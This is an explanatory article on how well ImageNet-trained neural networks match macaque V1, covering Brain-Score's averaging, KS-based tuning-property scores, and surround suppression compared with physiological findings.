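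V1 thus makes up a quarter of the neural score and an eighth of the overall score. A large improvement in a network's V1 score, from 0.40 to 0.56, would raise its overall score by 0.02. Within V1, a benchmark's weight depends on how many others share its level of the hierarchy. If the V1 score combined one predictivity benchmark and one group of ten property scores, predictivity would count for half of it and each property for a twentieth.

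Ahlert and colleagues checked whether such averages make sense by computing rank correlations between pairs of measures, using the 80 models that had scores on all the measures they considered. The average correlation was only 0.198, and some were negative, so a model that looks brain-like on one measure can be among the worst on another. Behavioural measures agreed with one another much more than neural ones did. Within V1, the texture scores agreed more with one another than with other measures, and so did the scores for receptive field size. If all the measures are sound, they capture several different kinds of similarity to the brain, and a model's average score depends on how many measures of each kind the platform includes.

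Behavioural scores also largely decided the ranking, despite the equal weights, because they varied more between models than neural scores did. They explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, while neural scores explained 33.33% (the sum exceeds 100% because the two overlap). The two models at the top of the overall ranking came 71st and 75th on the neural score.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of averaging. The first rescales each measure to have the same mean and spread before averaging. Its ranking correlated at 0.92 with Brain-Score's own, but with this method a model's score changes whenever someone submits another model. The second averages each model's ranks across the measures, and its ranking correlated with Brain-Score's at only 0.47. They described the differences in order as not "dramatic", which seems too mild for a correlation that low.

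Missing results distort the ranking further. Most models had 50, 33, 30 or 5 non-zero scores, probably because many submitters did not have their models rescored when new benchmarks were added. Among models with the same number of non-zero scores, behaviour explained an even larger share of the variance in the overall score.

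## Which V1 tuning properties do ImageNet-trained networks reproduce?

ImageNet-trained networks can reproduce each V1 tuning property that Brain-Score tests, but no single layer of an ordinary network reproduces them all. Marques, Schrimpf and DiCarlo (2021), in *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models*, repeated classic V1 experiments on hundreds of network layers and compared 22 properties with published measurements from macaques. Their comparisons became Brain-Score's property scores for V1.

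Because regression does not require any single unit to behave like a neuron, Marques and colleagues proposed a stricter hypothesis, in which each unit in a chosen layer stands for one V1 neuron and the whole layer stands for the V1 population. If so, randomly sampling the layer's units should produce the same histograms of tuning properties as recording from V1 neurons in a monkey. They call this a one-to-one mapping, although they never pair particular units with particular neurons.

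### Recording from a network

Marques and colleagues built their candidate models of V1 by combining different networks, layers and fields of view. They started with 13 networks:

- AlexNet and two VGG networks
- three ResNets, which are deep networks with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers
- two CORnets, whose stages correspond to areas of the ventral stream
- two BagNets, which recognise objects from small patches of the image
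- three more ResNets with unusual training. Two of these learned from photographs repainted in other styles, and one had adversarial training, which uses photographs altered slightly to fool the network.

Only one of the 13, CORnet-S, has recurrent connections. All take 224-pixel images, to which Marques and colleagues assigned four fields of view between 4 and 10°. Combining these with an average of about 14 early and intermediate layers per network gave 736 candidates.

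The first step, as in an animal experiment, was to find the receptive fields. The software presented small gratings, 0.33° across, at points 0.25° apart, and kept the units whose receptive fields were centred within 0.15° of one fixed location near the centre of gaze. Using a single location loses little information, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position.

The software then showed these units four sets of images. The orientation set had 1,152 gratings, combining 12 orientations, four spatial frequencies, three diameters for each frequency, and eight phases. The spatial frequency set covered 22 frequencies in 1,056 gratings, and the size set covered 12 diameters in 2,304 gratings. The fourth set had 225 synthetic textures and 225 noise images, from 15 families of texture. Physiologists use drifting gratings, but these networks take still images, so the eight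 phases substitute for one cycle of drift when calculating the F1/F0 ratio.

Network units have activations rather than firing rates, so Marques and colleagues converted them by multiplying every activation in a layer by one constant and adding another. They chose the constants to match two medians that Ringach and colleagues had measured in macaques: 0.82 spikes per second for the response to a plain grey image, and 33.8 for each unit's best response to gratings. For example, if a layer's median activation is 0 for grey and 2 for the best grating, the software multiplies every activation by 16.49 and adds 0.82.

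This sets a unit's resting rate, which the formula for circular variance does not specify. The choice matters mostly for units that respond weakly. For a unit with a cos² tuning curve, adding 0.82 spikes per second raises the circular variance from 0.5 to 0.52 if the unit's peak is 33 spikes per second, but to 0.62 if its peak is 5.

For each property, the software drew as many units as the original study had neurons, built a histogram with the same bins, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. It also applied each study's rule for which cells were responsive enough to count. A sample of 300 units from a layer with 64 feature maps is less varied than 300 distinct neurons, because it contains each kind of tuning four or five times on average.

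### Where the V1 histograms come from

The macaque data come from seven studies published between 1976 and 2016. Marques and colleagues used neurons with receptive fields less than 5° from the centre of gaze, because some properties change with distance from it. They had individual values for two sets of neurons, one that Ringach and colleagues had put online and one shared by the physiologists who recorded the texture responses. For the rest, they measured the bars of printed histograms with a digitising program, then rounded them to whole numbers of neurons.

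Most of the 22 properties are the standard measures of tuning or closely related measures, such as the orthogonal-to-preferred ratio. This ratio is a neuron's response to a grating at right angles to its preferred orientation, divided by its response at the preferred orientation. Two other properties, the ratio of circular variance to half-bandwidth and the orthogonal-to-preferred ratio minus the circular variance, combine measures of the same neuron.

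The ordinary texture modulation index can average zero across a population because every neuron responds equally to textures and noise, or because some neurons respond more to textures and others more to noise. The absolute texture modulation index separates these cases by ignoring the sign. Texture sparseness is high for a neuron that responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. The texture variance ratio compares how much a neuron's response varies between texture families with how much it varies between samples of the same family.

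### Comparing two histograms

To compare a layer's histogram with V1's, the software uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. It goes through the bins from left to right and works out, at each one, what share of each population has fallen in that bin or an earlier one. The KS distance is the largest difference between the two shares. Suppose a study recorded ten neurons and the software drew ten units:

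| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Units | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of neurons so far | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Share of units so far | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The KS distance is 0.3. The largest possible distance for these neurons is 0.8, which a layer would get if all its units were in bin 1, because the first pair of shares would then be 0.2 and 1.0. (With all units in bin 3, the distance would be 0.7.) Marques and colleagues divide the actual distance by this maximum, which gives 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the similarity is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Dividing by the maximum gives the worst possible layer a score of 0 whatever the shape of the V1 histogram.

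A second experiment on monkeys would not reproduce the first histogram exactly, so a perfect model should not have to either. The final score allows for this:

score = (1 − KS_model–brain) / (1 − KS_brain–brain)

Both distances are scaled as above. Marques and colleagues estimated the brain-to-brain distance by resampling the published neurons at random, a method called bootstrapping. This distance tends to be larger when the sample of neurons is small, which raises the score for the same similarity. In the example, a distance of 0.2 would give a score of 0.625/0.8, or 0.78. A larger sample might reduce the distance to 0.05, and the score would then be 0.625/0.95, or 0.66.

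Marques and colleagues describe a score of 1 as a match indistinguishable from V1, given experimental variability. But bootstrapping captures only the variability that comes from which neurons the electrode happened to reach. It leaves out differences between laboratories in electrodes, stimuli and the classification of cells. These differences can be large. For example, physiologists once disagreed about whether simple or complex cells were more common in monkeys. Neurons recorded by a second laboratory might well score less than 1 against the first laboratory's.

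The KS distance also penalizes a lack of variety only weakly. If all ten units in the example fell in bin 2, the cumulative shares would be 0, 1 and 1, and the distance would still be 0.3, the same as for ten units spread over all three bins. With many narrow bins, identical units at V1's median would have a distance of about 0.5 from V1. A score around 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a layer has any of V1's diversity.

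Marques and colleagues sorted the 22 properties into seven groups, averaged the scores within each group, and averaged the seven group averages into a composite score. The surround suppression index is the only property in its group, so it counts seven times as much as circular variance, which shares a group with six other properties. The Brain-Score competition of 2021–22 included a KS-based score of this kind, according to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer*.

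### What the candidates matched

For each of the 22 properties, at least one of the 736 candidates scored above 0.9. The last column of the table gives the feature of the candidates that best accounted for differences in the group's score. In that column, "receptive field" means the theoretical receptive field, the region of the image that can influence a unit.

| Group | Properties | Best score of any candidate | Strongest influence |
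|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | Preferred orientation, circular variance, orientation selectivity, half-bandwidth, orthogonal-to-preferred ratio, and the two combined measures | At least 0.95 for all seven | Receptive field |
| Spatial frequency tuning | Preferred frequency, frequency selectivity, bandwidth | At least 0.95 for all three | Receptive field |
| Receptive field size | Grating summation field, surround diameter | At least 0.95 for both | Receptive field |
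| Surround modulation | Surround suppression index | 0.90 to 0.95 | Layer depth |
| Texture modulation | Texture modulation index, absolute index | 0.90 to 0.95 for the first, at least 0.95 for the second | Layer depth |
| Response selectivity | F1/F0 ratio, texture selectivity, texture sparseness, texture variance ratio | 0.90 to 0.95 for sparseness, at least 0.95 for the others | Layer depth |
| Response magnitude | Highest mean response to gratings, to textures and to noise | At least 0.95 for all three | Receptive field |

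These are the highest scores from 736 attempts, so they show what this kind of network can do rather than what a typical layer does. The median scores range from 0.96 for preferred orientation down to 0.41 for surround diameter.

The properties that nearly every candidate matched are not very informative. V1 has neurons that prefer each orientation, in roughly similar numbers, so any layer with a good range of oriented filters will match the histogram of preferred orientations. Most candidates also scored very highly on the maximum response to gratings, but Marques and colleagues had already matched its median to V1's when they converted activations into firing rates, so the comparison tested only the shape of the histogram.

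Surround diameter is a harder test. The median candidate scored 0.41, which is probably worse than a layer of identical units would score if they all had V1's median surround diameter. But the candidates include some unpromising combinations of layer and field of view, which lower the medians. Scores varied especially widely for the grating summation field and the texture variance ratio, so the choice of candidate matters a great deal for these properties.

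No candidate matched every V1 tuning property. The best composite score was 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over repeated draws of units. Marques and colleagues used the same histograms to pick this candidate and to score it, so 0.81 may slightly overstate the match.

### Why one layer does not match everything

Marques and colleagues found a close match somewhere in these networks for every V1 property they tested. They therefore thought it more likely that the networks produce all of these properties, but in different layers, than that they cannot produce some of them.

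Candidates that scored well on one property did not always score well on others. Across the 736 candidates, scores for the grating summation field and the absolute texture modulation index correlated at −0.59, so candidates that did well on one tended to do poorly on the other. Scores for related measures, such as circular variance and the orthogonal-to-preferred ratio, rose together, with a correlation of 0.87. Other pairs were almost uncorrelated, such as surround suppression and spatial frequency bandwidth, at 0.04. The average correlation was 0.33 for two properties in the same group and 0.12 for two in different groups.

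Layer depth helps explain the conflicts. In some of the networks, such as ResNet-34, circular variance rose steadily with depth, so deeper units were less selective for orientation. Texture modulation and surround suppression also rose with depth. V1 neurons typically have considerable surround suppression but almost no texture modulation, so choosing a deeper layer for its stronger suppression also brings more texture modulation than V1 neurons typically have. Scores for receptive field size and texture modulation both depended on depth and on the theoretical receptive field, but peaked at different values.

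Changing the field of view alone cannot fix this, because doubling it to enlarge the receptive fields also halves every preferred spatial frequency. Only a narrow range of combinations of layer and field of view produced receptive field sizes close to those in V1.

Six simple features accounted for 67.3% of the variance in the composite score: the network's total depth, the field of view, the layer's depth, the layer's type, the number of units and the theoretical receptive field. Much of a candidate's score therefore depends on which layer the experimenter chose, and at what scale.

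The architectural limit that might cause this is less clear. In a convolutional network, units get larger receptive fields through larger filters, pooling or more layers, and each extra layer also lets them respond to more complicated patterns. In V1, size and complexity need not be linked in the same way, because signals from neighbouring neurons and later areas can widen the region that influences a cell. Marques and colleagues suggested that simply changing a network's filter sizes might remove some of the conflicts, in which case 0.81 is not a ceiling for feedforward networks.

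A perfect score on all 22 histograms would not show that a layer contains V1-like units. Suppose half of V1's neurons were sharply tuned for both orientation and spatial frequency, and the other half were broadly tuned for both. A layer in which half the units were sharply tuned for orientation and broadly tuned for frequency, and the other half were the reverse, would have the same two histograms but no units of either V1 type. The two combined measures detect this kind of mismatch within orientation tuning, but the score does not test how orientation tuning is related to spatial frequency, or spatial frequency to receptive field size. De Valois and colleagues and Cavanaugh and colleagues found these relationships in real neurons.

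Tuning properties can be compared jointly when data for individual cells are available. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* fits a Gabor function to each oriented receptive field in a network and plots the field's width against its length, both measured in stripe cycles, alongside the same measurements from macaque V1 neurons. Digitised histograms do not allow this because they do not record which values belong to the same cell.

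### One architecture, two scores

Later work shows how much the composite depends on such choices. Two research teams have since published the seven group scores for a ResNet50 with ordinary ImageNet training and no added V1 mechanisms. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) reports a composite of 0.805, almost the same as that of the best candidate in 2021. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) reports 0.637. Both teams used the network as a baseline for new designs and averaged its scores over three training runs.

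| Group | Pogoncheff and colleagues | Piper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Spatial frequency tuning | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Receptive field size | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Surround modulation | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Texture modulation | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Response selectivity | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Response magnitude | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Composite | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Receptive field size and surround modulation account for about 90% of the difference between the two composite scores. On the other five groups of properties, the networks score within 0.08 of each other.

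The likely reason is scale. Piper and colleagues recorded from the network's first block, where receptive fields are small. Pogoncheff and colleagues compared 20 layers and chose the output of the third block because it had the highest average of V1 predictivity and property scores. They also trained their network on 64-pixel images, which makes all the receptive fields larger because, for a given field of view, each pixel covers 3.5 times as many degrees as in a 224-pixel image. Either layer is a reasonable choice, but a claim such as "ResNet50 matches V1's surround suppression" means little unless it specifies the layer, the image size and the field of view.

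Pogoncheff and colleagues kept their V1 layer fixed while they altered the network. This is stricter than what most leaderboard entrants do, although the layer was still picked by its score.

Their repeated training runs also show how much a score can vary by chance. The standard deviation over the three runs was 0.011 for the composite, but 0.080 for receptive field size and 0.059 for response selectivity. Marques and colleagues had one set of trained weights for each network, so small differences between their networks on a single group of properties may come from the random starting weights rather than the architecture.

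Ordinary networks do not seem to have improved much on the 2021 result, at least until 2023. The highest property score on the leaderboard was 0.816 when Pogoncheff and colleagues wrote that year. Their networks reached about 0.86, but only with V1 mechanisms built in.

### Two classical models on the same test

Marques and colleagues ran the same test on two versions of the classical V1 model. One scored 0.90, well above every network, and the other scored 0.70, below many of them.

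The lower-scoring version is a copy of the filter model that Cadena and colleagues used as a baseline. Its Gabor filters cover a regular grid of eight orientations, three sizes, and three spatial frequencies for each size. It has simple-cell and complex-cell nonlinearities but no divisive normalization, and its filter settings do not come from neural data.

The higher-scoring version has 128 simple-cell and 128 complex-cell channels, with a field of view of 8°. For each channel, Marques and colleagues drew a preferred orientation and a spatial frequency from the distributions measured in macaques. They drew the filter's width and length from a joint distribution, so that the combinations are realistic. A normalization stage then divides each channel's response by the average activity of all nearby channels. The strength of this division varies between channels, following the suppression indices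 that Cavanaugh and colleagues measured. Three settings remained free, including the overall strength of normalization. Marques and colleagues tried 80 combinations of these settings and reported the best.

This model had a large advantage because it was built using the histograms of preferred orientation, preferred spatial frequency and surround suppression, and was then scored partly on those same histograms. The joint distribution of widths and lengths also determines much of how sharply the filters are tuned. For the networks, V1 data was used only to choose the layer and field of view. So the 0.90 does not show that hand-built filters better explain why V1 is tuned as it is.

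A fairly simple model can reach a score of 0.90 in a single layer, so the V1 histograms are compatible with one another at least to that level. The networks' conflicts between properties therefore come from the networks, not from inconsistent data. "Better than the classical model" is an ambiguous claim, because the two classical models differ by 0.20 and the best network falls almost exactly halfway between them. On neural predictivity, an adversarially trained network scores slightly higher than both classical models.

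### Do V1-like histograms go with better predictions?

Across the 736 candidates, the composite property score correlated with neural predictivity at 0.61. Marques and colleagues regarded this as a partial validation of both methods, since only neural predictivity involves fitting weights to neural responses. The correlation was similar when they replaced regression with representational similarity analysis (0.62), somewhat lower with single-unit matching (0.50), and much lower with centered kernel alignment (0.23).

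However, the two kinds of score are not independent. Seven of the 22 properties come from the same recordings of textures and noise that the predictivity benchmark uses. When Marques and colleagues took a plain average of the 22 properties instead of averaging by group, the correlation with predictivity was 0.56. It fell to 0.42 when they left out those seven, which means the remaining properties account for only about 18% of the variance in predictivity across candidates.

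Even this correlation may be due in large part to the unpromising candidates. The 736 candidates are different layers and scales of only 13 networks, and a layer whose receptive fields are the wrong size will probably score badly on both tests. The correlation therefore shows that both scores can be used to rule out such layers, but not that they would rank two well-chosen layers in the same order of similarity to V1.

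No single group of properties correlated with predictivity as strongly as the composite did. The correlations for individual groups averaged 0.31, and combining more groups into an average gradually raised the correlation. Spatial frequency tuning and response selectivity had the strongest links to predictivity and the related similarity measures, which makes sense because the benchmark consists of textures and noise.

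### Do they go with more human-like behaviour?

In 2021, Marques and colleagues also asked whether the models with the most V1-like layers made the most human-like mistakes in recognising objects. For each network and field of view, they took the layer with the highest composite score, which left 52 models.

The human data come from the 1,472 people in Brain-Score's original behavioural benchmark. In each trial, a person saw an object against an unrelated background for a tenth of a second and then chose between the correct name and one wrong name. Each of the 240 images had 23 possible wrong names, so the results form a table of 5,520 values that shows which images people confuse with which objects. To produce an equivalent table for a network, Marques and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of its second-to-last layer, using 2,160 other images. They then adjusted both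 tables for the overall difficulty of each object and correlated them.

The composite property score correlated at 0.79 with this measure of human-like confusions. Dropping groups of properties from the composite weakened the correlation, and neural predictivity in V1 correlated considerably less with the measure. Marques and colleagues concluded that recognition behaviour derives at least partly from low-level processing in V1, and that better models of V1 should lead to better models of behaviour.

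The correlation is high, but the 52 models are 13 networks at four fields of view each, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent models would. If the 52 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.66 to 0.87. If the four versions of each network are nearly redundant, the effective sample size is closer to 13 and the interval widens to 0.42 to 0.93. Both intervals are above zero, which supports a positive relationship, at least among these networks.

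The cause of this correlation is unclear, because the networks differ in depth, architecture and training, any of which could improve the V1 layer and the final output separately. Networks whose orientation tuning was closer to V1's tended to make less human-like errors, which fits poorly with the idea that V1-like tuning itself makes behaviour more human-like. Orientation tuning is V1's best-known property, so one would expect it to help if V1-like tuning improved recognition in general. Response selectivity had almost no relationship with behaviour. The correlation of 0.79 is therefore specific to the average of the seven property groups, whose individual relationships with behaviour differ.

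Ahlert and colleagues found weak correlations between pairs of measures on the leaderboard, which gives little reason to expect such a strong link everywhere. Their result does not directly contradict that link, because they compared many individual measures across different models, and a composite measure averages out some of the noise in its parts.

More recent work also raises the question of whether V1 is the right area to look at. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) describes a network with three stages that stand for V1, V2 and V4. Each stage learned separately and without labels from short artificial videos, made by panning and zooming across ImageNet photographs. When the researchers trained an object classifier on each stage, the one on the V2 stage handled distorted images best and agreed most with people's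 choices and errors. They cite the 2021 result as one of several that link V1-like early stages to human-like recognition, but say it remains unclear whether similarity to V1 or to V2 matters more. They measured similarity to each area with regression rather than property scores, so their experiment does not directly test the 0.79 correlation.

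## Why do feedforward networks show surround suppression, and is it like V1's?

Physiologists attribute V1's surround suppression largely to lateral connections between V1 neurons and feedback from later areas such as V2. Most ImageNet networks have neither, but purely feedforward networks still show suppression. A unit in these networks can subtract input from the surround, because it takes input from a wider region than the one that excites it, and training often gives the outer inputs negative weights. The resulting suppression depends on orientation much as V1's does, but depends on contrast differently.

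### Where V1's suppression comes from

The timing of suppression helps identify its source. Bair, Cavanaugh and Movshon (2003), in *Time Course and Time–Distance Relationships for Surround Suppression in Macaque V1 Neurons*, recorded from 92 complex cells while one grating on the receptive field and another in the surround switched orientation at random. On average, firing rose 52 milliseconds after the central grating changed to the preferred orientation and fell 61 milliseconds after the surrounding grating did. In some cells, the suppression arrived before the excitation.

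In a second experiment, on 31 cells, Bair and colleagues moved the inner edge of the surrounding grating outwards, so that the signal had further to travel across the cortex. Suppression seemed to cross 6 to 8 mm at about 1 metre per second, which takes 6 to 8 milliseconds. The thin fibres that run sideways within V1 conduct at only 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second and would need at least 30 milliseconds. Bair and colleagues proposed that the suppression comes through feedback from later areas instead, because fibres between areas are fast and neurons in later areas have receptive fields large enough to cover the surround.

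Not all the timing evidence agrees. *Dynamics of local input normalization* used a voltage-sensitive dye to follow a large population of V1 neurons in behaving monkeys, and found that suppression spread inwards from the surround at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second, about the speed of the lateral fibres. The two methods may be detecting different processes. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* uses data from 106 neurons to argue that several surround mechanisms work in different layers of V1 and respond to different stimuli.

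A more direct test is to silence the feedback. Hupe, James and colleagues, in *Response modulations by static texture surround in area V1*, surrounded a single bar with rings of other bars and found that the rings' effect on 70 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques did not depend on V2. But Nassi, Lomber and Born (2013), in *Corticocortical Feedback Contributes to Surround Suppression in V1 of the Alert Primate*, found that cooling V2 and V3 in alert macaques weakened the suppression. *Activity in lateral visual areas*, a study of mice, summarises the primate work as showing that silencing later areas reduces suppression in awake animals but not in anaesthetised ones.

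That summary does not fit one of the most precise experiments, which used anaesthetised marmosets. In *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* (2018), Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues gave V2 neurons a light-sensitive protein that reduces their activity, then shone a laser on V1 to silence the ends of the V2 fibres there while leaving V2 itself working. The average suppression index fell from 0.21 to 0.006 for gratings that reached just beyond the receptive field, but stayed at 0.58 for the largest gratings. They suggest that feedback from V3 and MT, two other visual areas whose fibres reach further across V1, still supplied the suppression from far away.

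The drop to 0.006 probably overstates the effect. For each cell, the analysis used the laser intensity that changed the receptive field size most, and it measured the near surround at the grating size to which the cell responded best under the laser. Both choices favour a large change. The diameter of the best grating rose from 1.27° to 1.83° in the raw data, but only from 1.15° to 1.34° in smooth curves fitted to the responses. Silencing V2 also cut responses to gratings that just filled the receptive field by about a third, so feedback can strengthen responses as well as suppress them.

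Lateral connections could still account for much of V1's surround suppression. *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* (Obeid and Miller, 2025) presents a circuit model in which connections within V1 carry the influence of the surround, and the model reproduces several features of the real suppression. Some of V1's suppression may instead come from its feedforward input, since neurons in the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus also respond less to large stimuli. It is therefore less surprising that feedforward networks show suppression, even though they lack two of its likely sources in V1.

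### How stacked convolutions subtract the surround

A layer whose filters are k units wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the width of a unit's theoretical receptive field, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. In VGG16, a slightly shorter version of VGG-19, a unit in the seventh convolutional layer can receive input from a region 40 pixels across. The unit may respond most strongly to a much smaller patch of grating, in which case the rest of the region can act as a surround.

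Surround suppression requires subtraction after rectification, once a first-layer unit has responded to the grating with a positive number. The negative stripes of an ordinary Gabor filter are not enough, because when a grating of the preferred frequency grows, its dark stripes fall on those negative stripes, and multiplying two negative values adds to the response.

Surround suppression can arise without lateral or feedback connections. For example, a second-layer unit might receive input from three neighbouring first-layer units, all tuned to the same orientation, with weights of −0.3, 1 and −0.3. A small grating drives only the middle first-layer unit, to a value of 1, so the second-layer unit's response is 1. A large grating drives all three to 1, which reduces the response to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and gives a suppression index of 0.6.

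Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, found this arrangement in AlexNet. They trained versions of AlexNet and VGG16 on ImageNet and measured the units' size tuning with gratings. For three example units in AlexNet's second layer, they looked at the weights on the first-layer filters that contributed most. Most of these sets of weights had one sign in the middle and the opposite sign around it. Three units are too few to show how common the arrangement is, but the mechanism is so simple that it probably isn't rare.

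The architecture allows surround suppression but doesn't guarantee it. In untrained copies of the networks, most units had suppression indices close to 0, though a second group had high ones. Pan and colleagues compared trained and untrained units in two layers, AlexNet's third and VGG16's ninth. Most of the trained units had indices close to 1, meaning they barely responded to the largest gratings. The average index for macaque neurons is 0.38, so training on photographs seems to have given these layers too much suppression.

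The network's mechanism also differs from V1's in how the inputs change. In the example above, a larger grating suppresses the unit by adding to its negative input, whereas in V1 a surround stimulus reduces both the excitatory and the inhibitory currents into the cell. Obeid and Miller's recurrent circuit reproduces this reduction. A deep feedforward network could partly imitate it if the units that supply the negative input were themselves suppressed, but Pan and colleagues did not test for this.

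### What contrast reveals

Subtraction and division can produce the same suppression at one contrast and quite different amounts at another. Let c be the grating's contrast, from 0 to 1. Suppose a subtractive unit responds with 100c to the centre alone, and the surround subtracts 44c. Suppose a divisive unit responds with 100c/(0.25 + c) to the centre alone and 100c/(0.25 + 2c) with the surround, because the surround adds as much as the centre does to the pool in the denominator.

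| Contrast | Subtractive: centre alone, with surround | Index | Divisive: centre alone, with surround | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 56 | 0.44 | 80, 44 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 25, 14 | 0.44 | 50, 33 | 0.33 |
| 0.06 | 6, 3.4 | 0.44 | 19, 16 | 0.16 |

The subtractive unit's index is 44c/100c, or 0.44 at every contrast, because c cancels. The divisive unit's index is c/(0.25 + 2c), which approaches 0 as contrast falls, because the constant 0.25 then dominates the denominator of the unit's response with or without the surround.

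The same cancellation happens throughout a network that consists only of weighted sums, rectification and max pooling. If the contrast halves, every activation halves, so no unit's suppression index changes. The grating size that gives the largest response doesn't change either, because the responses to all sizes halve together.

Real networks also add a constant to each sum, called a bias or offset, which breaks the proportionality. If the subtractive unit has an offset of −10, which acts as a threshold, its index is 0.49 at full contrast and 0.73 at a contrast of 0.25. With an offset of +10, the index is 0.40 and 0.31. This resembles division, but only because the unit now has a resting activity of 10. Subtracting the resting activity, as physiologists commonly do for complex cells, returns the index to 0.44 at both contrasts.

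Macaque neurons behave much more like the divisive unit. Cavanaugh and colleagues measured size tuning at several contrasts in 79 neurons. In their fitted model, the strength of the surround relative to the centre fell from about 0.65 at high contrast to near zero at low contrast. The summation field was about 2.5 times as wide at 6% contrast as at high contrast. Feedback from V2 and V3 does not seem to cause this widening, which persists when those areas are cooled (Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues, 2014, *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*). According to their model, losing the feedback shrinks the region over which V1 pools activity for normalization.

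Simple subtraction also fails to explain one of Cavanaugh and colleagues' example neurons. The neuron responded best to a patch 1.3° across, and adding a ring of grating between 1.3° and 2.7° reduced the response by 20%. A still larger ring had no effect on its own, but adding the first ring to it made the neuron fire at about 30% of its maximum. In a unit that only sums weighted inputs and rectifies the total, the first ring contributes the same amount in both cases, so it cannot suppress the response in one and increase it in the other. A divisive unit with overlapping centre and surround can do both, and several layers of subtractive units might too.

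Pan and colleagues ran the size experiment on their networks at full contrast and at 17% contrast. Some units preferred larger gratings at low contrast, as V1 neurons do, but only one layer, VGG16's eighth, showed a significant shift in that direction. In later layers, the preferred size was significantly smaller at low contrast. They also fixed the surround, varied the contrast of the centre, and fitted a subtractive and a divisive model to each unit's responses. The subtractive model fitted better in most layers, especially early ones, whereas Cavanaugh and colleagues found that the divisive model fitted neurons better. The subtractive model did not fit the units perfectly, so their suppression is not purely subtractive, as one would expect from several rectified layers with offsets.

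These networks had no divisive stage. The original AlexNet divided each unit's activity by that of units in neighbouring feature maps, but Pan and colleagues replaced this step with batch normalization, which after training only rescales and shifts each feature map by fixed amounts. The mismatch in contrast was therefore found in standard feedforward networks, and networks with divisive normalization may behave differently.

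### Suppression by similar surroundings

In V1, a surround suppresses a neuron most when its orientation matches the centre's, and much less, or not at all, when the two are at right angles. Pan and colleagues tested this by keeping a patch of the grating that evoked the strongest response in the centre and changing the orientation of the grating in a ring around it.

On average, most layers of both networks behaved like V1. The response was lowest when the ring's orientation matched the centre's and highest when it differed. In some layers of VGG16, a ring at a very different orientation raised the response above that to the centre alone. In V1, the tuning curves for the centre's orientation and the surround's have a correlation of about −0.86, because the orientation that excites a neuron most in the centre suppresses it most in the surround. The average correlation was also negative in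 every layer of the networks. In untrained networks, the surround curves were flat.

Individual units vary a lot, which the averages don't show. Pan and colleagues kept only units whose centre took up 30% to 70% of the theoretical receptive field and whose responses varied enough to measure. This left about half the units in most layers and very few in the earliest ones. Many of the remaining units had noisy curves, and some responded to the surround alone, which a V1 neuron by definition does not do.

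Gratings can test only a few kinds of similarity, so Pan and colleagues also used an algorithm to design the surrounds. For each unit, it first adjusted the pixels in the centre to produce the largest response, then held the centre fixed and adjusted the surrounding pixels to make the response as small, or as large, as possible. The most suppressive surround usually looked like more of the centre, with the same colours, the same stripe width or, in later layers, several copies of the same swirl. The surround that raised the response most looked different from the centre. Units whose preferred images looked like parts of objects were often exceptions. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent experiment on V1 neurons, though they point out that a similar search could work without access to gradients.

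In V1, the surround also tends to suppress a neuron most when its orientation matches that of the central grating, even if that grating is 45° away from the neuron's preferred orientation. *Strong recurrent networks compute the orientation tuning of surround modulation* (2012) reports that this behaviour is very common in macaque V1 and argues from theory that it requires strong local recurrence.

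VGG16 does it without any recurrence, from about its sixth layer onwards. Pan and colleagues explain how with two first-stage units and one output unit. Unit A gives 1 for horizontal stripes in the centre and loses 0.8 if there are horizontal stripes in the surround. Unit B does the same for vertical stripes. Both are rectified, and suppose the output is 2A + B, so that it prefers horizontal:

| Centre | Surround | A | B | Output |
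|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | None | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Horizontal | Horizontal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Horizontal | Vertical | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Vertical | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical | Horizontal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical | Vertical | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With vertical stripes in the centre, a horizontal surround lowers A's input to −0.8, but A's output is already zero and rectification keeps it there. Only a vertical surround can reduce the network's output. The recurrent theory's claim that only recurrence can produce this orientation-dependent suppression is therefore too strong, although V1 may well rely on recurrence. The effect was weak in AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and absent from the early layers of VGG16.

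That depth is a problem for anyone who wants to model V1 with a single layer. In most layers beyond the earliest, enlarging a patch of noise suppressed the units more than enlarging a patch of natural texture. Physiologists have found the same in V2, and existing divisive models of V1 don't explain it. The layers with the most V1-like surrounds therefore also have some V2-like behaviour. There is a similar conflict between suppression and texture modulation in the surround property scores.

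The networks also do not reproduce how suppression in V1 depends on the position of the surrounding patches. In V1, patches of the preferred orientation suppress most when they lie directly beyond the ends of the central stripes. In the networks, the position of these patches made little difference. When the patches' stripes were at right angles to the central ones, the effect of position did not match V1's.

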